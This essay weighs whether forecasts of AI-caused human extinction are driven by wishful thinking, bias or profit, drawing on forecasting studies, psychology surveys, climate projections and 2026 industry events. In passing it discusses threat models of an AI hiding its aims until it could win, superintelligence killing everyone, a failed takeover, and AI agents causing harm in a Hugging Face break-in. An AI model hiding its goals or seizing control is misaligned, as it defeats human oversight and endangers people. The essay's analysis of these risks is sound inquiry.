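The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The writer C. S. Lewis named one version "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that you needn't prove people wrong if you can explain how they came to be mistaken.

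Lewis's own example was a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, you have to check his sums, not study his mind. If the sums are right, his wishes don't matter. In the same way, the argument that a hostile AI would wait until it could win depends on whether the AI could hide its aims and last long enough. Whether the argument's author secretly enjoys the thought of the apocalypse has no bearing on either question.

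Motives matter when we have to take somebody's word for a claim. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that the case for doom is strong, and a forecaster who has studied the case says "doom". Without any special motive, the forecaster would say this 90% of the time if the case were strong and 30% of the time if it were weak.

In 1,000 such situations, the case would be strong in 50 and weak in 950. The forecaster would say "doom" in 45 of the 50 strong cases and in 285, or 30%, of the 950 weak ones. So when the forecaster says "doom", the chance that the case is strong is 45 in 330, or about 14%. If a motive raised the 30% to 80%, the forecaster would say "doom" in 760 of the weak cases, and the chance would fall to 45 in 805, or about 6%.

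| | Forecaster with no motive | Forecaster with the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Says "doom" if the case is strong | 90% | 90% |
| Says "doom" if the case is weak | 30% | 80% |
| Your belief after one says "doom" | 14% | 6% |
| Your belief after three independently say "doom" | 59% | 7% |

The last row shows that agreement among three forecasters should change your mind if they are unbiased and reached their conclusion independently, but should barely change it if they share a motive.

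Even so, a forecaster's desire to believe in doom can at worst make their testimony worthless. If you gave doom a 5% chance before hearing that testimony, learning about the motive is no reason to go below 5%.

Most arguments about AI depend partly on trust in the author's judgement, because few readers can check a claim about protein chemistry or computer security. A motivated author can also write an argument in which every sentence is true but leave out the best objections. Readers can find those objections by reading the other side, which will have looked harder for them.

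### What would show bias in a group

One sign of bias is that forecasts match the forecasters' wishes or interests. If people whose income depended on fear of AI gave higher estimates than equally well-informed people whose income didn't, that would be suspicious. But people who already expect disaster are more likely to take such jobs, so the difference wouldn't prove bias. Forecasts collected before and after people changed jobs would be much better evidence.

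*Uneven standards of evidence* are easier to test. In an experiment Kunda published in 1987, people found a research claim less convincing when it implied bad news for themselves. A researcher could run a similar test on AI forecasters by writing two reports of the same experiment, identical except that one concludes that AI systems hide their aims and the other that they don't. Each forecaster would read one version, chosen at random, and judge the quality of the method. If worried forecasters rated the method highly only when it found deception, or sceptics only when it didn't, they would be applying a double standard.

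A third sign is a failure to update, which is harder to interpret. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, months of argument hardly changed either side's views, but people may reasonably stand firm if they hear nothing new. Asking forecasters beforehand what would change their minds is a better test. In the institute's follow-up study, the sceptics said how far a run of deadly AI disasters by 2030 would raise their estimates. If the disasters happened and their estimates stayed the same, they would need to explain why.

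Anyone running these tests should apply them to both sides. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning*, Dan Kahan, who studies how people judge risks, says that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. He also warns that people may notice this only in those who disagree with them, which could itself be motivated reasoning.

### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

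Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran one test of this kind. She collected public predictions of when people would be able to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She compared the dates with when each predictor would turn seventy, and they reportedly matched. Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine Wired, turned this into the "Maes-Garreau law", also named after the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict a wonderful technology for the latest date at which they could still benefit from it.

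Nobody kept Maes's data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law again with a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 of these. If the law held, most of the predicted dates would have fallen close to the predictor's expected death, but only 12 (22%) fell within five years of it on either side. If predictions were spread evenly from 30 years before the expected death to 30 years after, 17% would fall in that window.

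AI Impacts tested the law differently, using a later version of the data to check whether older people predicted shorter waits for AI. Under the law, a 30-year-old with fifty years to live should predict AI in about fifty years, and a 70-year-old in about ten. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

A weaker version of the claim is only that people tend to predict AI within their own lifetimes. Kelly's small search supported this version, but it is much weaker evidence about motives. More than a third of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, and a 40-year-old who predicts it in twenty years will probably live to see the date, whatever they wish for.

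Armstrong and Sotala mention a more cynical explanation for the popularity of such dates: AI seems close enough to make the predictor's work important, but far enough off that nobody will prove the predictor wrong before retirement. That would be a motive, though twenty years is also just a convenient round number. (They also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but Grace found that they had misread a column in the spreadsheet. The mistake doesn't affect the test of ages.)

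AI Impacts treats the result as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence these predictions, but notes that human-level AI might not save anyone from death, so the law could still hold for predictions about mind copying. It suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Neither test helps much in judging predictions of doom, because someone who hopes to live forever has a strong motive not to believe that AI will kill everyone within their lifetime.

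### Good-story bias

People can also misjudge the future for reasons unrelated to what they want to be true. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom suggests that if films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make a good story, which he calls good-story bias. Humanity suddenly dying out without warning would make a worse film than heroes driving off an army of robots, so it may seem far-fetched even if it is much more likely.

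The bias toward good stories mostly favours partial disaster over extinction. A failed AI takeover that kills a billion people before the survivors win makes a better story than a takeover in which everyone dies in the same minute, because it has heroes and an ending. Correcting for the bias would therefore raise the share of AI catastrophes expected to end in extinction, which is a problem for the view that people predict extinction because it is dramatic.

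But many partial disasters are dull too. A careless laboratory could release a virus that kills 12% of humanity and then dies out, with no villain and no final battle. Correcting for good-story bias should make such accidents seem more likely too, and wars against robots less likely, so it affects the comparison less than it first appears to.

The size of the bias is also unknown. Bostrom offered it as a supposition and warned that even firm evidence about how people misjudge their personal risks might not apply to existential risks.

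## The charge that AI doom is wishful thinking, and the comparison with climate change

Anyone who watches films can pick up good-story bias. Critics make the more pointed charge that people who predict extinction by AI get something out of believing it. They usually compare it with climate change, which does gradual, uneven harm and takes decades of replacing boilers and arguing about where to put power lines to address. Extinction by AI would end every problem at once, including climate change. Someone who expects it soon has little reason to plan for old age, and can feel that history's most important event depends on the few people who saw it coming.

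The charge is stronger if belief in doom shares a premise with hope for paradise. According to a 2025 New Statesman review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's early work presented godlike AI as an alternative to piecemeal reform. On this view, someone who moves from hope to doom expects a different outcome but still believes that AI will soon make ordinary politics irrelevant. A reader of *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that a story with only two endings, salvation and destruction, offers people relief from uncertainty.

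Critics combine at least four different claims, and each of them predicts something different.

| Version | What critics claim | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Doom is desired | Forecasters want the end to come | Higher estimates from people who would welcome it |
| Doom is flattering | The belief brings comfort or importance | Believers who are calmer about other threats, or whose estimates rise with their standing |
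| Doom is profitable | The belief brings money, attention or an advantage over rivals | Estimates that change when a forecaster's income does |
| Doom is religious | The belief repeats old stories of the apocalypse | Predictions that follow the old story even where the evidence points elsewhere |

### Do people who predict doom want it?

Yudkowsky has put the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5%, and Soares puts it above 95%. Neither seems to want this outcome. Sigal Samuel's essay for Vox, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, says that Yudkowsky began by trying to speed up the creation of superintelligence. He still thinks it is desirable in principle, because it could help people settle other solar systems before the Sun dies. If his forecast had followed his wishes, he would have kept predicting paradise. Soares compares the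 situation to a car heading for a cliff and wants everybody to stop the car.

Many others who predict doom say they hope to be wrong. People can be mistaken about what they want, but those who spend their careers trying to prevent an outcome probably don't want it. So the first version of the charge is weak if it means that forecasters want everyone to die.

The charge of wishful thinking is more plausible if the wish is for superintelligence itself. Someone who has hoped for superintelligence since their teens has a motive to believe that it is possible and near, and may keep believing this after losing confidence that it will be friendly. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. The forecaster's probability of extinction is then 5%, which is lower than the 8% they give to a recoverable catastrophe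 that people cause with weaker AI. If an old enthusiasm for superintelligence raises the 10% to 40%, the probability of extinction rises to 20%. Extinction now seems much more likely than the lesser catastrophe, even though the forecaster never wanted anyone to die.

So a wish for paradise could lead people to believe claim (a), that extinction is likelier than a non-existential catastrophe, even if it is false. There is little evidence that this happens. The test that checked whether people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them found no such pattern, but it could only detect a wish to live long enough to benefit.

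### Is the end of the world a comforting belief?

If the belief were comforting, people who held it should worry less about other threats and see less need for action that requires sacrifice. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues have published the most relevant evidence. They surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. The preprint of their study, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, describes six pilot studies with 2,079 participants and a preregistered main study of 1,409 Americans.

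The researchers used the pilot studies to build a questionnaire about five dimensions of belief in the end of the world. In the main study, each participant then read about one randomly assigned type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated its severity and said how much of its harm they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. The table combines results from Petrova (2026), *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*.

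| Belief about the end of the world | Response to the risk |
|---|---|
| It is near | Saw the risk as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Saw the risk as more severe |
| A divine or supernatural force will cause it | Gave less support to extreme action |
| I have some control over it | Accepted drastic government measures more readily |
| It will be a good thing | Tolerated more risk, but also gave more support to extreme action |

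Nearly a third of the participants thought the world would end in their lifetime. People who predict extinction by AI within a few decades hold the first two beliefs in the table, that the end is near and that humans will cause it. Among Americans in general, these beliefs went with more alarm about global risks, and the first also went with more support for drastic action, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the beliefs were comforting.

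The last row gives the charge some support. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. This closely resembles how critics describe people who work on AI risk. But the comfort depends on the utopia, and nobody would be alive to enjoy one if AI killed everyone. The description therefore fits someone who expects AI to bring either paradise or extinction, and who hopes to help decide which, much better than it fits someone who is nearly certain of extinction.

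The study has clear limits as a test of AI forecasters. It shows which beliefs go together, but not whether one causes another. Some participants took "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others took it to mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation. Supporting martial law in a survey has no consequences for the participant. The researchers found it puzzling that people who saw the end as good wanted more extreme action. Billet has also said that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change, which is hard to reconcile with his finding that people who think the end is near want more action.

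People can be drawn to a belief because it makes them feel important, and this may tempt them more than feeling calm does. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one speaker who attributes the whole discussion to men's anxiety about losing status. Efforts to prevent doom are a poor answer to this part of the charge, because people can only see themselves as rescuers if they believe there is a danger. A forecaster could hope to be wrong, work hard to prevent extinction, and still overestimate its probability because the work feels important.

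But people who want to feel important have little reason to predict extinction rather than a lesser catastrophe. Somebody who prevented an engineered plague from killing 800 million people would be among the most important people who ever lived. The wish to matter might raise a person's estimate of the probability of every large disaster, which would leave extinction's share of the total about the same.

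### Who profits from predicting extinction?

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, lists what people can gain by raising alarm about AI. Large companies can use fear to win regulation that burdens their competitors, especially those that release their models freely. Founders can impress investors by suggesting that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Legislators and companies can present themselves as saviours, and businesses that help others comply with new rules gain customers.

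Ng also describes how alarm might grow without dishonesty. He has seen people make mild statements about danger, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. After a few steps, some continue partly because they want to stay consistent with what they said earlier. This is the most testable part of his letter, because researchers could collect one person's statements over ten years and compare the changes with developments in AI and in the person's career. Ng offers only his own observations. He adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies.

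The incentives are real, but most of them reward a different message from "everyone will die". A company that wants to attract investors needs its AI to sound powerful and controllable. If it said that nobody can build superintelligence safely and that everybody must stop, it would put itself out of business. A company that wants the law to restrict freely available models can make its best case by warning that terrorists could download one and design a virus. Such misuse would probably end in a lesser catastrophe than extinction. Commercial interest therefore explains talk of danger in general better than it explains the belief that extinction is the most likely disaster.

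Employees of organisations that campaign against superintelligence do depend on the more extreme message for their salaries, but they could also have taken those jobs because they already held these views.

The AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought extinction by AI much more likely than the superforecasters did. This could be partly because some of the experts presumably had careers that depended on AI being important. But the two groups gave extinction a similar share of the total probability of an AI catastrophe. This rough comparison suggests that if money distorted the experts' forecasts, it raised their estimates of lesser catastrophes by almost the same proportion as their estimates of extinction.

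### An old story about the end

Many critics say that AI doom sounds religious. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, quotes a Washington Post article in which critics say the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, works out the comparison in detail and finds the same six steps in religious prophecies and in stories about AI:

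| Step | Religious version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed world | Sin and suffering | Mortal bodies and limited minds |
| A prophecy | A warning of what is coming | Superintelligence will free people from their bodies |
| Trials | War, famine and disasters | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| A threat to survival | The final battle between good and evil | A superintelligence that doesn't share human values |
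| Rescue | God intervenes | Researchers learn to control the AI |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom on earth | Abundance and digital immortality |

Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. That doesn't follow, because the religious outline fits real dangers just as well. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last moment, and asteroids do sometimes hit the Earth. A resemblance to religion is evidence about how people tell stories, not about whether an AI could hide its aims or outlast the people who maintain it.

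The religious stories in Thelot's outline also end differently from the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. The worthy usually survive the trials and enter a better world. A forecaster who unconsciously copied this story would predict a terrible catastrophe followed by a recovery. So if religious stories bias forecasts of AI disasters, they should make a lesser catastrophe seem too likely and extinction too unlikely.

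In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that the fear of technological doom is much younger than this. He finds no popular fear of it during the early Industrial Revolution, or in the 1860s, when trains and mass production were transforming daily life in cities. He dates its start to right after the First World War. In the following years, the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attacks. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same proportion as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets.

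Later generations feared radioactive fallout, then famine from overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. Landau-Taylor thinks people wait twenty or thirty years for each predicted apocalypse and then lose interest. His history is one-sided in places. For instance, he treats nuclear winter as largely discredited, but RAND's researchers took it seriously enough to include in their study. Still, he is right that confident predictions of collapse have often failed.

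How much those failures count against AI doom depends on whether people predicted extinction or a disaster that some would survive. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors will see only failed ones, however dangerous the world is. But worldwide famine in the 1970s would have left plenty of witnesses, and it didn't happen. The record is therefore better evidence that experts exaggerate large but survivable disasters than that they exaggerate extinction.

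Landau-Taylor's explanation relies more on audiences than on forecasters. Careful researchers describe what might happen and state their assumptions, and journalists, activists and novelists pass on the most vivid parts. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, was treated this way and needed an added note explaining that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Even if no researcher had a biased view of either outcome, a newcomer could easily hear about extinction ten times for every mention of a recoverable AI disaster. This would explain why public discussion concentrates on extinction.

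Samuel's complaint about worldviews is broader. She read Yudkowsky and Soares and then their opponents, and found each side persuasive in turn, but she could hardly hold both views in mind at once, as with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. She suggests checking the assumptions behind each story. This is good advice, but it applies equally to the view that AI is a normal technology, so it gives no special reason to distrust the people who predict doom.

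### What climate scientists expect

The United Nations Environment Programme released its latest report on greenhouse gas emissions in October 2026. The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since preindustrial times, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the agency now calls a temporary breach of the 1.5°C limit "inevitable". Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the projections.

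| What governments do | Expected warming |
|---|---|
| Keep their current policies | 2.8°C by 2100, and more afterwards |
| Fulfil their latest pledges and continue with similar efforts | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | About 2.1°C |
| Follow the path with the lowest peak that the report considers | 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century, with about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 |

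The outcome in the last row would require emissions in 2030 to be 18% below their 2025 level, but the pledges would cut them by 5% to 8%. Another five years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate would raise the peak temperature by about 0.1°C. Critics who say that climate change is hard to face have this kind of problem in mind, where no single year decides the outcome and each delay makes it slightly worse.

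The harm to people from climate change is severe and unequal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that those least responsible are suffering first and worst. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. This projection leaves out storms, wars and other diseases, so the full toll could be much higher. Economists' estimates of the financial losses differ too much for any single figure to be useful.

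Scientists warn of severe harm from climate change rather than extinction because the damage grows with each fraction of a degree and people can respond to it. They can move, build defences, grow different crops and, above all, cut emissions. Some changes, such as the loss of ice sheets or coral reefs, may be irreversible, but none would affect everyone at once. RAND's researchers likewise concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* criticises, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 0.1% from climate change and 10% from misaligned AI.

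At the World Health Organization's estimated rate, climate change would kill 1.25 million people in five years, but a catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths in that time, over 600 times as many. The critics are therefore comparing extinction by AI with a harm far too small to count as a catastrophe, while the dispute is over whether AI is more likely to cause extinction or a lesser catastrophe. Someone who finds climate change too depressing to think about could still estimate well how an AI disaster would end.

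Neglect of climate change is also weak evidence that belief in AI doom is wishful thinking, because people who sincerely held that belief would neglect climate change too. Anyone who accepted Ord's estimates would have a good reason to work on AI first, since they make misaligned AI a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares this reasoning to that of some American evangelicals, who care less about the climate because they expect the world to end soon, and grants that both positions are internally consistent. To show that a wish for comfort leads to the belief, critics would have to find people who were tired of slow problems before they took up AI doom.

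### Climate doom and climate science

The contrast with climate change is less sharp than critics suggest, because climate change has its own predictions of doom. A commenter on *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* who had worked on climate for almost ten years said there were very strong apocalyptic pressures in climate circles too. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* reports that scholars have described climate change as a secular or "green" eschatology, meaning a doctrine of the last things. If some people find sudden doom easier to believe in than slow harm, they can find predictions of sudden doom about climate change too.

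The philosopher Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024), suggests that we can tell whether people believe a prediction of doom or are entertained by it from the quality of the evidence they cite and whether they make sacrifices because of it. A worldwide poll in May 2012 found that 8% of people expected the world to end that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar finished. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans, which they would never have had to repay if the world had ended. Levy suspects that some people treat climate breakdown in the same way, as a prediction "more to be enjoyed than feared".

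Climate scientists pass both parts of Levy's test. They collect evidence under hostile scrutiny from well-funded sceptics, and some are anxious about the future or have decided not to have children. Levy thought it was probably too soon to judge the experts who predict doom from AI.

The behavioural part of the test is easier to apply to AI experts, since some have spent their whole careers on the problem. But it measures sincerity, and a biased forecaster can be sincere. In the 1840s, for example, a few followers of the American preacher William Miller reportedly abandoned their businesses because they expected the world to end.

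The part about evidence is more useful. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that one would expect Yudkowsky and Soares's book to be filled with evidence for the claim in its title, but it isn't. The three run an AI company, so they have an interest in the opposite conclusion, but any reader can check the book. The break-in at Hugging Face has since provided better evidence of unintended harm by AI agents, but hardly any about whether a more capable AI would kill everyone.

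*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, whose author was an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, argues that climate scientists deserve more trust because their predictions come true. All 17 climate models in one review of work from 1970 to 2000 correctly projected warming, and ten got the rate about right. AI researchers, on the other hand, had promised too much since the 1950s. Readers of the essay made three good replies:

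- Scientists proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone could observe the warming, so a warning can be scientific before events confirm it.
- The models' successes concern temperature. No prediction of a climate *apocalypse* has come true, and most climate scientists don't predict extinction in their official work.
- Recent forecasts of AI progress have often been too cautious.

The third reply looks stronger now than when the readers made it, because AI matched top virologists years before most biosecurity forecasters expected. The author accepted that such cases made the risk from AI somewhat more credible.

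The first reply has limited force, because the history of climate science shows that a theory can be right before its predictions come true, but not that a particular theory about AI is right. Nineteenth-century physicists could measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, long before they could detect its effect on the climate. Nobody has an equally direct measurement linking today's AI systems to the death of everyone. The essay's author also used "apocalyptic" for both extinction and disasters that leave survivors, including a nuclear war that killed 99% of people. The two need to be separated here, because climate science has a strong record on gradual harm but none on extinction, so it offers little help with the extinction share.

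### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

If extinction were a welcome escape from slower problems, reading about it should make those problems seem less pressing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this with 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated outcomes of AI, including extreme ones and present harms such as bias and misinformation.

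The warnings raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, probably by chance. If headlines about extinction do distract people, the effect is too small or unstable to show up reliably.

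Reading five headlines is very different from spending ten years among people who talk about extinction. The main results also concern AI's present harms, so they don't show whether people would care less about the climate. They are evidence against the idea that thinking about extinction immediately makes smaller problems feel unimportant, but it could still have that effect more slowly on committed believers.

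Distraction could also happen in institutions. A foundation could, for example, move its grants from present harms to extinction even if public opinion stayed the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

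## The same charge against those who expect little harm

People who expect AI to do only manageable harm may also have reasons to want to believe it. The belief lets them keep a well-paid job at an AI company with a clear conscience, save for retirement as usual, and avoid looking like cranks. If such gains count against people who predict extinction, they should count equally against people who expect less harm, and accusing either group of motivated reasoning requires the same kind of evidence.

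### What people could gain from dismissing the danger

Critics most often accuse people who dismiss AI of seeking comfort. Mounk argues in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* that AI will divide history into two eras and that too many people are still in denial about it. Big Think's *The rise of AI denialism* attributes the public's belief that AI is stalling to denial, the first stage of grief, over the prospect that humans will no longer be the cleverest beings on Earth.

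The nearest experimental support comes from Engelmann and colleagues, whose participants were worse at recognising patterns that might be followed by an electric shock. But both articles are about people who think AI is overrated. Someone can agree that AI will change everything and still expect humanity to survive it, so proof that some people deny AI's abilities wouldn't show that wishful thinking causes doubts about extinction.

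Some people with careers in AI companies give high estimates of the danger, though they would be expected to give low ones if money made people dismiss it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on giving AI systems the right aims, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him and adds that he doesn't consider current models an extinction threat.

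Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. According to Coxon, people at the company understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, quotes him as saying that there sometimes seems to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify continuing. If he is right, money may strengthen people's belief that their rivals are worse without changing their estimate of the risk of extinction. A survey that measured only the probability people assign to doom would not detect this effect.

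Coxon also says that many executives and senior researchers tone down their public remarks to sound sensible, but admit their fear in private. That would be a case of *fear of looking foolish*. His claim is one man's account of private conversations, and Hubinger's open reply shows that not everyone holds back in public. Researchers could test the claim by asking the same people for both signed and anonymous estimates. Embarrassment could also raise the estimates people give, since someone whose friends have all talked about doom for years may find a low estimate harder to admit.

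### A hopeful kind of disaster

The charge of wishful thinking can also be made against someone who expects AI to cause a terrible but recoverable disaster, because a disaster that alarms everyone and leads them to fix the problem is a hopeful story too. People who believe this story can take the danger seriously without accepting that the first big mistake might be the last. Companies that believe it can keep building and expect to learn from their failures. Even Coxon finds some hope here, describing events like the Hugging Face attack as "warning shots" that make it more thinkable for American companies to agree informally to slow down.

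A hopeful person would want a warning that does little harm, though, like the Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody. A wish for reassurance should therefore lead people to expect more small failures and a lower chance of extinction, but not to expect more catastrophes in between. It explains why people expect warnings better than it explains why they think a lesser catastrophe is more likely than extinction.

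The wish is more likely to distort what people expect to happen after the warning. Suppose someone thinks a clear warning has a 50% chance of happening, and that a good response has a 50% chance of following it. The hopeful story needs both, so its probability is only 25%, but people can easily forget the second number.

Governments' first reactions to the events of 2026 were discouraging. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September, President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

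### How the forecasters scored

Some people may dismiss the danger because they assume that the future will resemble the present. This explanation is easier to test than the others because some forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that could be scored by mid-2025, and reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

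Individual forecasters did no better than the simple assumption that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. So assuming that the future will resemble the present isn't necessarily bad reasoning. These assumptions did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

AI changed quickly. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

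| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. In 2026 the institute said recent results suggest its median expert is still underestimating it.

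The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the experts' probability for all four together would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four results reflect the same surprise, that AI systems improved faster than people expected, so the experts deserve much less credit than that.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they did not underrate new technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters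 in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

All of this provides little evidence about extinction, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risks. A forecaster who misjudges when AI will win a mathematics medal can still be right about what a superintelligence would do to people.

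In their forecasts for later dates, the superforecasters expected a larger share of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, perhaps because they thought only later systems could kill everyone. If those systems arrive earlier than expected, the superforecasters may need to raise both the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the share that end in extinction.

### People who acted against their own interests

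Actions can be better evidence of belief than words if they involve some sacrifice. In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. CNN covered the letter under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

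That headline overstates what they signed. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. The letter also does not spell out the threats to humanity's existence, so people with very different views of the danger could sign it.

Signing was also easier for some employees than for others. thezvi quotes one count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Amodei signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Meta declined to comment and Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

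Anthropic's higher figure could mean that worried people choose to work there, or that it is easier to sign something after your boss has. The signatures from Google and Meta are therefore better evidence of conviction. But even people who cared only about their company's profits might have signed, because a slowdown that applied to every company would not make any of them fall behind the others. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing, which was to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

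*Coxon gave up much more.* Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own their shares, and he left after four. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received theirs. Coxon says he no longer has anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

Suspicious readers can still find other motives. Coxon owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival, although he accused many people there of not taking the stakes seriously, which seems unlikely to raise the company's value. His announcement also got more than 115 million views, and some people enjoy attention more than money. The simplest explanation is that he meant what he said, but sincere people can be wrong, as William Miller's followers were.

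The motives of company heads are harder to read. Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September, while Anthropic was preparing a public share sale that could be one of the largest ever. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk's company had raised $20 billion to build more capable AI.

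In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei is very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* accepts that Amodei may have good intentions, but argues that his proposals would protect Anthropic from new competitors, who would find it harder to afford to follow the rules.

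A company in Anthropic's position also has a legal reason to talk about danger. John Coffee, an expert on securities law, explains in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that once regulators have approved a company's account of its risks, its liability for fraud is limited if disaster strikes. The same article casts doubt on Altman's statement that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because of safety concerns, since the company had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready.
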